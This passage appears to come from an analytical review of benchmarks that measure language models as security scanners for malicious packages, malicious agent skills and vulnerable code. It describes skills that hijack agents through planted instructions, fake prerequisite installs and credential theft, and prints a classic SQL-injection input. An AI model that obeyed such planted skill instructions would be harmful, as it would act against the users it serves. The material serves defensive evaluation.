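Preprocessing helps with large files but can remove useful evidence from ordinary ones. On files below 25,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna's miss rate rose from about 5% to about 7% with preprocessing, based on the published totals. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues acknowledge that the preprocessing tool is meant for large files.

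The low false positive rates are the most impressive result. A rate that rounds to 0.0% means at most one false alarm in 2,442 safe files. But the models judged single files, and the researchers kept only malware with its malicious code in a JavaScript file, so the models were always given the file containing that code. A scanner in real use has to check every file in a package, and the packages in the npm study's speed test averaged 47 files. At one false alarm per 2,442 files, it could wrongly flag about 2% of packages that size.

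The malicious packages came from human review or a public database, and Socket's staff helped label them. If Socket's own scanner first flagged many of them, the sample would be skewed towards malware that language models already recognise.

The same researchers also tested a three-stage procedure based on SocketAI. It missed about 10% of malicious files with each of the three models, while the rebuilt version on GPT-4.1 mini missed 56% of malicious packages. The two tests also differed in the malware and the number of files to read, so the newer models may not be the only reason for the improvement. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the plain question missed 7.3% of malicious files, compared with 9.5% for the three-stage procedure, and cost less than a tenth as much.

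### How MalSkillBench got its labels

The largest test for skills here is MalSkillBench, from a team that Wenbo Guo also led. It has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 safe ones. Only 703 of the malicious skills come from the wild, and another 27 are from the test suites of existing scanners. A language model without safety training wrote the other 3,214 by taking real, harmless skills and adding attacks modeled on known malicious packages and collections of hostile prompts.

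Each generated skill had to pass a test of whether its attack worked. A coding agent loaded the skill in an isolated container and received an ordinary request that fitted the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring software recorded the files, processes and network connections that followed. A skill passed if it was supposed to contact a certain address and the recording showed a connection to it. Otherwise, a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, could judge from the records whether the attack had happened. Skills that failed were rewritten up to three times. In the end, 3,214 of 3,757 candidates passed.

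This is strong evidence for attacks that run code, but weaker evidence for the 1,300 generated skills that attack only through their instructions. An agent that adopts a new role or gives a biased answer leaves no trace in the system records, so these labels depend mostly on GPT-5.4 mini's reading of the agent's answer. A skill also passed if the agent noticed the hostile instruction and refused it.

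GPT-5.4 mini also runs inside two of the scanners in the test, so attacks that it fails to recognise may be missing from the benchmark, which would inflate those scanners' scores. The effect is probably modest, since the judge read the agent's answers and not the skills. Two researchers also checked 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label.

The safe skills are the most downloaded ones on ClawHub, a public marketplace, and had passed its security screening.

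### Model-based scanners catch more and flag more

| Scanner | Language model inside | Recall | Safe skills flagged, of 4,000 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 937 | 23% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, LLM mode | GPT-5.4 mini | 92.7% | 1,465 | 37% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | GPT-5.4 mini | 86.6% | 620 | 16% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | None | 35.6% | 384 | 10% |
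| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules only | None | 28.7% | 548 | 14% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | None | 28.7% | 82 | 2% |
| VirusTotal | None | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |

VirusTotal, a Google service, checks files with many antivirus engines. Both it and Snyk's scanner look for specific known signs of malware. They rarely flag safe skills but miss most malicious ones.

The models in the top three rows help scanners tell malicious skills from safe ones, rather than just making them flag more skills. When Cisco's scanner adds GPT-5.4 mini to its rules, $d'$ rises from about 0.9 to 1.8. For Sentry's scanner with Claude Haiku 4.5, it rises from about 0.5 to 2.9. But the model alone doesn't determine the results. Cisco's LLM mode and AI-Infra-Guard both use GPT-5.4 mini, but Cisco's LLM mode flagged more than twice as many safe skills.

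None of these scanners used a frontier model, so the counts don't predict how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would perform on the same skills. The only frontier result on skills so far in this comparison comes from brin-bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 missed 22% of the 50 flagged skills.

The usefulness of such a scanner depends on how many skills are malicious, and estimates vary widely. Guo and colleagues cite a Snyk count of 76 malicious skills among 3,984 on ClawHub, or 1.9%. At that base rate, about 8% of Sentry's alarms, 5% of Cisco's and 10% of AI-Infra-Guard's would be real. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. At that rate, fewer than 1% of each scanner's alarms would be real. The paper also cites a Cisco report that a single campaign once accounted for roughly 20% of ClawHub. During a campaign like that,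 around half of the alarms could be real.

Detection depends just as much on the kind of attack. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99% of attacks that used scripts but 75% of those that used only instructions. Cisco's LLM mode caught 97% and 83%. Both caught only about a third of the skills that try to slip biased or false content into an agent's answers. Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that the strongest scanner collapses on attacks through instructions, but their results don't support this, because Sentry's full mode still caught 98% of them.

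The ranking is very different on the 703 skills found in the wild. VirusTotal caught 88% of them, up from 22% on the whole benchmark, while AI-Infra-Guard fell to 74%. VirusTotal did better because 87% of the wild skills deliver malware, mostly by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, and it recognised 99% of those. It caught only three of the 33 skills that steal credentials. Two accounts had published 81% of the wild skills.

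Guo and colleagues conclude that testing on wild skills alone is misleading. That is right for a defender who wants to know how well a scanner detects unfamiliar attacks. But a defender who mainly faces the skills attackers publish today might reasonably prefer VirusTotal, which had 88% recall and four false alarms in 4,000. That recall probably overstates how well VirusTotal would detect a new campaign, because the researchers found the wild skills by starting from public reports, which antivirus companies can also read.

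### Why safe skills look suspicious

Many safe skills install helper programs, run shell commands and ask for access tokens, just as malicious ones do. Even the instructions that take over an agent resemble normal ones, since a harmless skill may also give the agent a role, tell it how to answer and set it a goal. A scanner therefore has to decide whether the skill's stated task justifies what it asks for. For example, Ou and colleagues would expect a skill that deploys software to use the network and run commands, but not one that processes documents.

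The same problem exists on npm, where legitimate tools such as husky and prisma use install scripts, as most malware does. Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can compare what a package or skill does with its stated purpose. The false alarms in MalSkillBench suggest that small models still do this badly.

### When the model adds nothing

In a much smaller test, adding a language model made Cisco's scanner worse. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested the scanner on 80 malicious and 60 safe skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. With rules only, it caught 91% of the malicious skills and flagged 33 of the safe ones. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, it caught 85% and flagged 40 safe ones. This gave it an $F_1$ of 0.72, slightly below the 0.73 it would get from flagging every skill.

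The rules-only result also differs greatly from the one in MalSkillBench, where the same scanner caught 36% of malicious skills and flagged 10% of safe ones. The skills differ, and the thresholds may too. Truong-Le and colleagues turned alert counts into verdicts using cutoffs they chose on a separate set of skills, and a scanner's published recall is hard to interpret without knowing the rule that turns its warnings into a verdict.

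They then built their own system, which runs each skill in a restricted sandbox that blocks dangerous actions but records what the skill requested. A language model then reviews this evidence. With the text of the skill alone, the model scored an $F_1$ of 0.70, again no better than flagging everything. Evidence from the sandbox raised the score to 0.85, and adding matches from fixed rules raised it to 0.89. The full system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills, the same share as Cisco's scanner with Qwen3, but flagged five safe skills compared with the scanner's 40.

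Five false alarms among only 60 safe skills are compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate anywhere from about 3% to 18%. The comparison with Cisco's scanner changes the whole system at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the language model. The comparison within the paper's own system is more informative, because the model stayed the same and only the evidence it received changed.

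Ou and colleagues found the same pattern with five compact models, small enough to run on local machines. In their system, ordinary programs collect suspicious actions from the whole skill, and the model works out what the skill is for before judging whether those actions fit. The system did better than asking the same model directly in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 73.6 points of $F_1$ on a scale of 100, so the model alone scored at most 26.4 in that case. In a test with equal numbers of safe and malicious skills, a model scoring that low would miss at least two thirds of the threats.

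## How well do models tell vulnerable code from safe code?

These two lines of Python both look up a customer's orders by name:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

The first line joins the name to the rest of the query, which allows SQL injection. A visitor who enters `x' OR '1'='1` as a name turns the condition into `customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'`. The second half is always true, so the database returns every customer's orders. The second line puts a placeholder in the query and sends the name separately, so the database looks for a customer named `x' OR '1'='1` and finds no match.

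A model could get this pair right just by looking for the question mark, but that method fails on a slightly longer query. If the programmer uses a placeholder for the name but then appends a sort column that the visitor also chooses, the line has a question mark and is still open to attack. The query is safe if the program accepts only "date" or "price" as the sort column, but that check may be in another file. To judge the query, a model has to follow the visitor's text through the program and work out whether anything keeps unsafe text out of the query.

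Researchers classify such flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each type of software weakness. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89.

### Safe code that is meant to look vulnerable

In September 2026, AWS released Deception Benchmark, which tests whether models can tell such pairs apart. It has 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages, covering more than 70 CWE categories. Only 9,695 samples count towards the score. AWS mixes in the unscored samples and keeps the labels secret to make it harder to tune a system to the test. AWS has an interest in the threat detection market. Computertrends' Czech article *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* lists GuardDuty and Continuum among AWS's detection services.

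The scored samples come in two kinds. In the 6,988 code-level challenges, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a subtle fix, and both look suspicious. In the 2,707 environment-gated challenges, only the deployment around the code changes. For example, the code may allow server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider makes the server send requests to addresses they choose, such as internal systems. If the sample includes a network policy that blocks those requests, AWS labels it safe.

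That label is debatable. Many reviewers would still want to know about the flaw, because somebody could loosen the network policy next month. A model asked whether the code contains a vulnerability could reasonably answer yes, while one asked whether an attacker could exploit it in this deployment should answer no. The exact wording of the prompt therefore matters a lot, and AWS's announcement doesn't include it.

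Still, the surroundings matter in practice. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an AI agent re-graded 75% of 9,967 high-severity cloud findings. About half of its verdicts relied on evidence beyond the flagged resource. Because these are the agent's own verdicts, they don't show how often it was right.

### How AWS checked the labels

Several reviewers checked each label without seeing one another's verdicts or the reasoning behind the label. If they disagreed, AWS weighed the original reasoning against the challenge, and people decided any unresolved cases. AWS repeated this until reviewers contested fewer than 3% of the scored samples, and it aims for fewer than 1% after human review. AWS never changes a disputed label. It moves the sample to the unscored pool, so a mistaken objection can remove a sample from scoring but can't introduce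 a wrong label.

A human check of 100 random scored samples found no errors. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, or roughly 290 wrong labels. Even if all of those were vulnerable samples labeled safe, they would make up only about 6% of the safe samples, too few to explain the false alarms reported below.

In the audit, AWS sends only unresolved cases to people, which suggests that many of the first reviewers were language models. If so, models' verdicts matched these labels during the audit, but models then got about half of the safe-or-vulnerable verdicts wrong in the test. The reviewers may have had more time, more context or more than one attempt. The audit may also have moved most of the samples that were hard for models into the unscored pool.

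### Nearly everything looks vulnerable

AWS tested 12 models from five providers, each with two prompts and a single-pass verdict. The direct prompt asks for a classification. The proof-of-exploit prompt tells the model to flag code only if it can show how an attacker would exploit the flaw. These are the error rates for six of the models:

| Model | Safe code flagged, direct | Vulnerabilities missed, direct | Safe code flagged, proof of exploit | Vulnerabilities missed, proof of exploit |
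|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |

With the direct prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 missed one vulnerability in a thousand, but only because it flagged almost everything. The published rates imply that about 52% of the scored samples are vulnerable, so a program that flagged all of them would be 52% accurate. Opus 4.6 reached 55.9% and Opus 4.8 only 53.8%. Mistral Large flagged 99% of the safe code and missed nothing, which makes it nearly identical to that program. (AWS writes that models catch "up to 95 percent" of real vulnerabilities with this prompt, but its own table shows that 95% was the worst result.)

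None of the 24 combinations of model and prompt got the false positive rate below 10%, so none met AWS's minimum standard for production use, which requires both false positives and misses to be below 10%. GPT-5.4 with the proof-of-exploit prompt came closest, at 10.1%, but it missed a third of the vulnerabilities. That prompt reduced false positives and increased misses for every model, as a stricter threshold for flagging code would.

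Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.5 was less accurate than GPT-5.4 with both prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol was less accurate still. With the proof-of-exploit prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol was 58.9% accurate, while Llama 3.3 70B, a much older open model, was 72.2% accurate. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, with 77.3% accuracy on the direct prompt, about 14 points above the next best model. AWS's announcement mentions GPT-6 Astra but includes no results for it.

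AWS says the environment-gated challenges were the hardest because models flagged the code and ignored the network policy next to it. Its table doesn't separate these challenges from the code-level ones, but they make up 28% of the scored samples. If they make up the same share of the safe samples, Opus 4.6 flagged at least 88% of the safe code-level samples, even if it flagged every safe environment-gated one. Its false alarms therefore can't come mainly from a disagreement about whether a network policy makes code safe. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives a minimum of 19%, so environment-gated challenges could account for more than half of its false alarms.

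### How much of this comes from choosing hard samples?

AWS built the samples in a loop. It generated a sample, tested it on frontier models, made it harder if they judged it correctly, and tested it again. This process filtered out samples that the models easily got right.

Discarding or rewriting the easy samples makes scores lower than they would be on ordinary code. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 ordinary safe programs, a false positive rate of 10%. If a tester then discards 850 of the 900 programs the model judged correctly, the same model flags 100 of the remaining 150, a rate of 67%. Rewriting the easy programs until the model misjudges them, as AWS did, can push the rate higher still. AWS didn't say in its announcement what share of the samples it discarded or rewrote, so the 91.3% can't be converted into a rate for ordinary code.

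The loop also seems to have affected the two error rates differently. Models caught 95% to 100% of the vulnerable samples that remained, which they shouldn't have done if AWS had removed every one that was easy to judge. Perhaps AWS kept or dropped pairs as a whole, so an easy vulnerable sample stayed in whenever the model misjudged the safe sample paired with it.

Selection may also distort the ranking, because any model that AWS used in the loop is tested on samples chosen for that model's own mistakes. AWS's announcement doesn't name the models it used, and Opus 5 may have done well partly because it wasn't one of them. But Llama 3.3 70B and AWS's own small model, Nova 2 Lite, are unlikely to have been the frontier models in the loop, and they still flagged 84% and 89% of the safe code with the direct prompt. The samples evidently cause errors in models generally, not just in the ones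 used to select them.

AWS has good reasons for testing this way. It wanted a test "calibrated to the frontier, not below it," because a test that every model passes is useless for comparing them. Safe code that looks dangerous also produces the false alarms that waste engineers' time, and a low false positive rate on code that nobody would suspect is weak evidence of how a model handles such code.

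*OpenAnt* (2026) points out that Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark, two older and widely used collections of test programs, are public and therefore probably in current models' training data. AWS avoided this problem by writing new samples. The older programs also contain clues that let a model guess the type of flaw without analyzing the code. The paper cites research in which detectors scored 10.5% higher on average on synthetic sets such as Juliet than on real code.

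These are good arguments for using Deception Benchmark to compare models or track their progress, but the 91% figure doesn't estimate how often Opus 4.6 would wrongly flag code in somebody's repository. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* also cautions, as AWS does, that single answers from general-purpose models don't measure the performance of complete security products.

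### The same models on a less hostile test

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, May 2026) tested six frontier models on 150 C, Java and Python functions from an existing public test set. The published results imply that 78 of the functions are vulnerable and 72 are safe. Every model got the same prompts and had to call each function vulnerable or benign and name the CWE category of any flaw.

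| Model | Vulnerable functions caught, of 78 | Safe functions flagged, of 72 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 | 9.7% |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 45.8% |

Two of these models were also in AWS's test. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 36% of the safe functions in this test and 85.5% of the safe samples in AWS's test with the direct prompt. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 33% and 81%. The tests also used different prompts and programming languages, so selection may not fully explain the gap. But the gap is large enough that anyone quoting a false positive rate for either model should name the test.

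Even 33% is a lot of false alarms. The models still tended to answer "vulnerable", especially on C code, where four of the six had recall of at least 95% and precision of at most 58%. Dahiya and colleagues think models treat direct memory handling, which is normal in C, as a sign of danger whether or not there is a flaw. They also blame training data biased towards examples of vulnerabilities, but they don't test this.

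The top-scoring model, Defense-LLM, comes from SuperIntel, where Dahiya and colleagues work. The company made it by further training an open model with 80 billion parameters on security data, and Dahiya and colleagues conclude that the field needs specialized models. They designed Defense-LLM to answer "benign" when it is uncertain, so some of its low false positive rate comes from a stricter threshold for flagging code. Its lead over Codex 5.3 is also small, with 131 functions judged correctly against 125. The test had only 72 safe functions, so Defense-LLM's measured false positive rate of 9.7% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 19%, and Codex's 15.3% with roughly 9% to 25%. The test doesn't show that Defense-LLM is better than the best frontier model, though Defense-LLM is probably better than most of the others at avoiding false alarms.

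Dahiya and colleagues also use strict scoring. They count a detection only if the model names the exact CWE category, so a model that finds the flaw but gives it a related category is scored as having missed it. For instance, models often confused SSRF with open redirect, a flaw that sends a visitor's browser to an address the attacker chooses. The strict scoring makes the models' recall lower than it would be in a plain safe-or-vulnerable test. It doesn't affect the false positive rate, because a safe function has no category to match.

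SC Media's *AI security’s cost bottleneck isn’t tokens* reports that the vendor Contrast Security ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.8 million lines of code that nobody had prepared for a test and got 3,560 findings. That is about two per thousand lines, so most functions drew no warning. A panel of three models then reviewed 523 findings that Claude Opus 4.7 had produced on a smaller sample. The panel confirmed 14.9% of them and left 57% for review, of which about half were false positives. If the findings it neither confirmed nor left for review were all false, roughly 43% of the 523 were real. Contrast's security chief argues that companies need deterministic tools instead of pure AI scanning, so the company has a reason to emphasize the false alarms. The scan's miss rate is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws the code contains.

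### Can anyone judge a function without its callers?

A more basic objection to tests like that of Dahiya and colleagues is that a single function may not contain the answer. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, give an example from TensorFlow Lite, a machine learning library. The function splits a block of data into equal parts, and one of its lines boils down to this:

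```c
input_size % num_splits == 0
```

The line checks that the data divides evenly by the number of parts. If some other part of the program calls the function with `num_splits` set to zero, the division crashes the program. If every caller first checks that the number is above zero, nothing can go wrong. The function itself is the same in both cases, so a model that gets only the function can at best guess. (Here a caller could pass zero, and the flaw has an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, CVE-2021-29599.)

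To find out how common this is, Risse and colleagues took 300 functions labeled as vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular datasets. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading the functions and the patches that changed them. Only 151 of the functions contained the vulnerability. Many of the others had merely been changed in a patch that fixed a vulnerability elsewhere. For all 151, the researchers needed information from outside the function to establish that it was vulnerable, usually what its callers pass to it or what the functions it calls return.

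They then took 90 functions labeled safe and, for each one, tried to invent a reasonable program in which it would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. One of these functions copies fields from one record to another, and it crashes if a caller passes it a null pointer instead of a record.

If functions are so hard to judge alone, something else must explain the high scores. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurred in a function, ignoring word order. On BigVul, one of the three datasets, it reached an $F_1$ of 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector. On Devign it reached 0.62, compared with 0.68. On DiverseVul it failed, reaching 0.11 compared with 0.48. Word counts don't show what the code does, so a classifier can score well on at least two of the datasets by doing something other than finding vulnerabilities. This doesn't prove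 that the published detectors used the same clues.

Given this objection, a false positive can be a sensible warning. A model that flags the division above has no information about the callers, and a developer may well want the warning even if the code is labeled "safe". Research on static analysis already separates manifest bugs, which are wrong whatever the caller does, from latent bugs, which depend on the caller. A test with only "safe" and "vulnerable" labels can't represent latent bugs. Letting the model abstain would better reflect the missing information, but if Risse and colleagues' sample is typical, it would have to abstain on nearly everything.

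It's hard to say how far this objection applies to the newer tests. Risse and colleagues studied datasets of mostly C code. Codex 5.3 correctly classified 83% of Dahiya and colleagues' functions, which it couldn't have done by guessing. Either those functions were easier to judge alone, or the model used clues like the word counts, or its training data included the public test set. AWS's environment-gated samples partly answer the objection because they include the relevant context with the code.

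### Giving the model the whole project

Another approach is to include the code that calls the function. *Large Language Models Cannot Reliably Detect Vulnerabilities in JavaScript* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForgeJS, a program that finds published vulnerabilities with a fix on GitHub and saves each project as it was before and after the fix. The resulting benchmark, ArenaJS, has 1,437 projects, each in both versions. In December 2025, ArenaJS was already measuring whether a model can tell real vulnerabilities from false alarms, though AWS calls Deception Benchmark the first to do so.

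One of the projects is deep-override, a small library that merges JavaScript objects. These objects inherit properties from a shared template, and an attacker who can write to the template can make every user an administrator. Three property names lead to the template. The vulnerable version blocks only one of them, `__proto__`, while the fixed version blocks all three. A model that has only learned to associate `__proto__` with this flaw will flag both versions.

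Fei and colleagues score more leniently than Dahiya and colleagues. Different databases had filed the deep-override flaw under CWE-1321, CWE-915 and CWE-471, and 16% of a sample of 50 vulnerabilities had such discrepancies. The scoring program therefore accepts any category from the same family. To see how much their choices mattered, the researchers ran GPT-5 on whole projects and on snippets, with both ways of matching:

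| Input | CWE matching | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project | Same family | 37.3% | 28.1% | 32.1% |
| Snippet | Same family | 61.2% | 28.0% | 38.4% |
| Whole project | Exact | 20.7% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| Snippet | Exact | 41.5% | 19.2% | 26.2% |

Exact matching cut recall on whole projects by more than half, although the paper elsewhere gives a much smaller drop in $F_1$, to 26.8%. Exact matching can't have lowered recall as much in Dahiya and colleagues' test, where most models still caught about 90% of the vulnerable functions.

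More surprisingly, GPT-5's recall stayed the same and its precision fell when it saw whole projects instead of snippets. Whole projects should have helped if its main problem was that snippets leave out the calling code. With equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed versions, these figures imply that GPT-5 raised an alarm on about 47% of fixed projects and 18% of fixed snippets. More code gives a model more chances to raise a false alarm, and GPT-5 apparently gained little from the extra information.

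However, some of those alarms may be correct, because the developers fixed one flaw and the rest of the project may contain others that nobody has found. This affects whole projects much more than snippets. The whole-project inputs are also incomplete. Their code averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 500 lines, while deep-override alone has 2,347 lines. A library's callers are also mostly in other people's projects. More than 1,200 npm packages depend on deep-override, and their code determines whether an attacker can reach the flaw.

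The other models did about as well as GPT-5. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an $F_1$ of 36.6%. All seven are from 2025 and well behind the current frontier. They were also told to report only findings with a confidence of at least 0.8, which must have made them miss more vulnerabilities. Fei and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the models miss more than three quarters of vulnerabilities at a false positive rate of 0.5%. For most of the models, they give the same miss rate at that setting as at the ordinary one, where the models flagged far more than 0.5% of the fixed projects.

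In their most telling experiment, they took the existing projects and added harmless calls to dangerous-looking functions, such as database queries whose text no visitor can change. AWS had instead searched for safe code that fools models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's $F_1$ fell from 35.9% to 4.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 36.6% to 20.0%. Claude's recall fell as steeply as its precision, from 34.8% to 4.0%, although the real flaws were still there. It probably reported the decoys and overlooked the vulnerability beside them.

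## What does a security instruction change?

Claude Opus 4.6 raised alarms far more often in one benchmark than in another, although both asked it for a security verdict and took its first answer. In brin-bench, it caught 43% of the flagged threats and called 1.3% of the safe artifacts dangerous. In AWS's Deception Benchmark, with the direct prompt, it caught 99.9% of the vulnerabilities and flagged 91.3% of the safe code.

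It's tempting to credit the wording of the two prompts. Signal detection theory even seems to support this. Besides $d'$, it has a measure of where the threshold lies, called the criterion, which Dong and colleagues give as

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(r) + z(f)\right)$$

A $c$ of zero puts the threshold halfway between the average safe artifact and the average threat. A positive $c$ means the model has a bias against flagging, and a negative $c$ means it has a bias toward flagging. Opus 4.6 has a similar $d'$ on both tests, about 2.0 on brin-bench and 1.7 on AWS's test, but its $c$ changes much more, from +1.2 to −2.2.

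But the tests differ in more than the wording of their prompts. Superagent mostly used web pages, domains and skills, labeled by its own scanner. AWS used programs with audited labels and chose ones that frontier models struggled with, a selection that would produce many false alarms under almost any prompt. Each test measures $c$ from the midpoint of its own artifacts, so +1.2 and −2.2 aren't on the same scale. Neither company's announcement includes the exact prompt.

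Models can miss most threats when the security prompt is minimal. In *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 checked installation instructions under such a prompt. They raised few false alarms but missed most of the hostile instructions, especially indirect ones. The researchers didn't test a stronger prompt, but they expect it would catch more hostile instructions and flag more harmless files, because ordinary installation instructions also contain shell commands and web addresses.

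### The same code under different wording

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), Shahriar, Cai and colleagues kept the code fixed and changed only the text around it. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 safe counterparts from PrimeVul, a public dataset. They also used 2,212 vulnerable Java and Python functions, but had no safe counterparts for these, so they could measure only recall on them.

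The neutral prompt was "Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable." The researchers then reframed this prompt in two ways. The first added a sentence about consequences, stating either that recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly and avoids delays from false alarms, or that missing vulnerable code can lead to a serious breach. The second changed the task, asking the model either to verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations of them.

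Framing changed recall by an average of 33.2%, measured as the gap in recall between the reassuring and alarming versions divided by recall under the neutral prompt. On the C and C++ functions, the average gap was 25 percentage points when the framing concerned the consequences and 20 when it concerned the task. Every model had higher recall with the alarming version. Shahriar and colleagues also varied what the prompt said about the code's author and about an earlier scan, with smaller average effects of 18.4% and 23.5%.

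The warning about a breach most resembles a security prompt, but average recall with it was 0.2 points below the neutral prompt. The version about keeping development moving cut recall by 25 points. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate vulnerabilities with breaches, while the wish to keep development moving gives them a new reason to answer "safe". If so, a developer who writes "look for threats, but don't hold up the team" may lose more recall from the second half than they gain from the first, though the study did not test that combination.

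Asking for violations did raise recall, by 16 points on average. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Recall, neutral | False positive rate, neutral | Recall, "identify violations" | False positive rate, "identify violations" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 63% | 92% | about 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 86% | 94% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52% | 49% | 68% | 64% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39% | 38% | 76% | 75% |
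| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% | 28% | 65% | 64% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall rose by 19 points, and its false positive rate rose by about 28 points (calculated from its recall and precision). Across all 48 combinations of model and wording, each additional point of recall came with a 0.994-point increase in false positive rate. Precision stayed close to 50% in nearly every condition, about what random guessing would achieve on a test where half the items are vulnerable. Shahriar and colleagues compare the wording to a volume knob because it makes a model more or less likely to say "vulnerable" without making it better at finding vulnerabilities.

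Some of the extra detections were right only by luck. When the prompt credited the code to a senior security engineer, GPT-5.2 became more suspicious (most models became less so) and changed its verdict on nine vulnerable functions from safe to vulnerable. A test that scores only the verdict would count all nine as successes, but GPT-5.2 identified the actual flaw in only two of them and part of it in two more. In the other five it reported something else. For example, one function could crash when a file contained duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 reported a nonexistent dangling pointer (a reference to memory that is no longer valid).

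### How far does the volume knob go?

The near-perfect link between recall and false positives is less surprising given how poorly the models distinguish vulnerable functions from safe ones. Under the neutral prompt, Llama 4 caught 91.3% of the vulnerable functions and flagged 90.8% of the safe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the better models, had a $J$ of only 0.10. A model that can't tell two functions apart will treat them alike under any prompt, so whatever raises recall also raises the false positive rate by about the same amount.

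The study is good evidence that rewording a prompt doesn't enable a model to tell threats from benign cases when it had almost no ability to do so before. It is much weaker evidence about packages and skills, where models can often tell them apart fairly well. On brin-bench, a prompt that only loosened Opus 4.6's threshold might raise recall by 34 points and the false alarm rate by fewer than nine, which some users would gladly accept.

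The setup also limited how much a better prompt could help. The models had to reply with only a verdict and an explanation of at most ten words, so an instruction to analyze the code carefully couldn't have led them to write out an analysis first. Being told to "identify potential violations" is also different from being asked whether code is vulnerable, because code can break a guideline without giving an attacker anything to exploit. Some of the new false alarms may have been reasonable responses to the changed instruction.

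Finally, a fixed system prompt gave every model the role of security reviewer in every condition. Shahriar and colleagues therefore measured the effect of rewording a security task and did not test adding a security instruction to a model that had none.

### Does asking for an exploit improve discrimination?

AWS's two prompts allow a similar check on a different set of code, because the same models judged the same samples under both. The proof-of-exploit prompt seems like the kind of instruction that could improve discrimination, since it asks the model to work out an attack before flagging anything. The last three columns below are arithmetic from the error rates that AWS published:

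| Model and prompt | Recall | False positive rate | $d'$ | $J$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct | 99.8% | 95.7% | 1.16 | 0.04 | −2.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, proof of exploit | 83.6% | 32.5% | 1.43 | 0.51 | −0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 94.8% | 41.5% | 1.84 | 0.53 | −0.71 |
| Claude Opus 5, proof of exploit | 83.2% | 24.9% | 1.64 | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | 99.1% | 92.5% | 0.93 | 0.07 | −1.90 |
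| GPT-5.6 Sol, proof of exploit | 76.9% | 58.6% | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.48 |

The new prompt raised $J$ for all three models, and by a very large amount for Opus 4.8. But it raised $d'$ only for Opus 4.8, and only somewhat. It lowered $d'$ slightly for Opus 5 and nearly halved it for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The measures give different results because $J$ depends on the threshold as well as on discrimination. When the threshold is very low, the model flags nearly all code, safe or not. Recall and the false positive rate are then both close to 100%, so $J$, the difference between them, is small however well the model discriminates. Suppose the proof-of-exploit prompt had left Opus 4.8's $d'$ at 1.16 and only raised its threshold until it flagged 32.5% of the safe code. Its recall would have been 76%, and its $J$ would have risen from 0.04 to 0.44. The actual $J$ was 0.51, so the higher threshold alone could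 account for most of the improvement in $J$. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives a recall of 87% at its new false positive rate, but its actual recall was only 77%.

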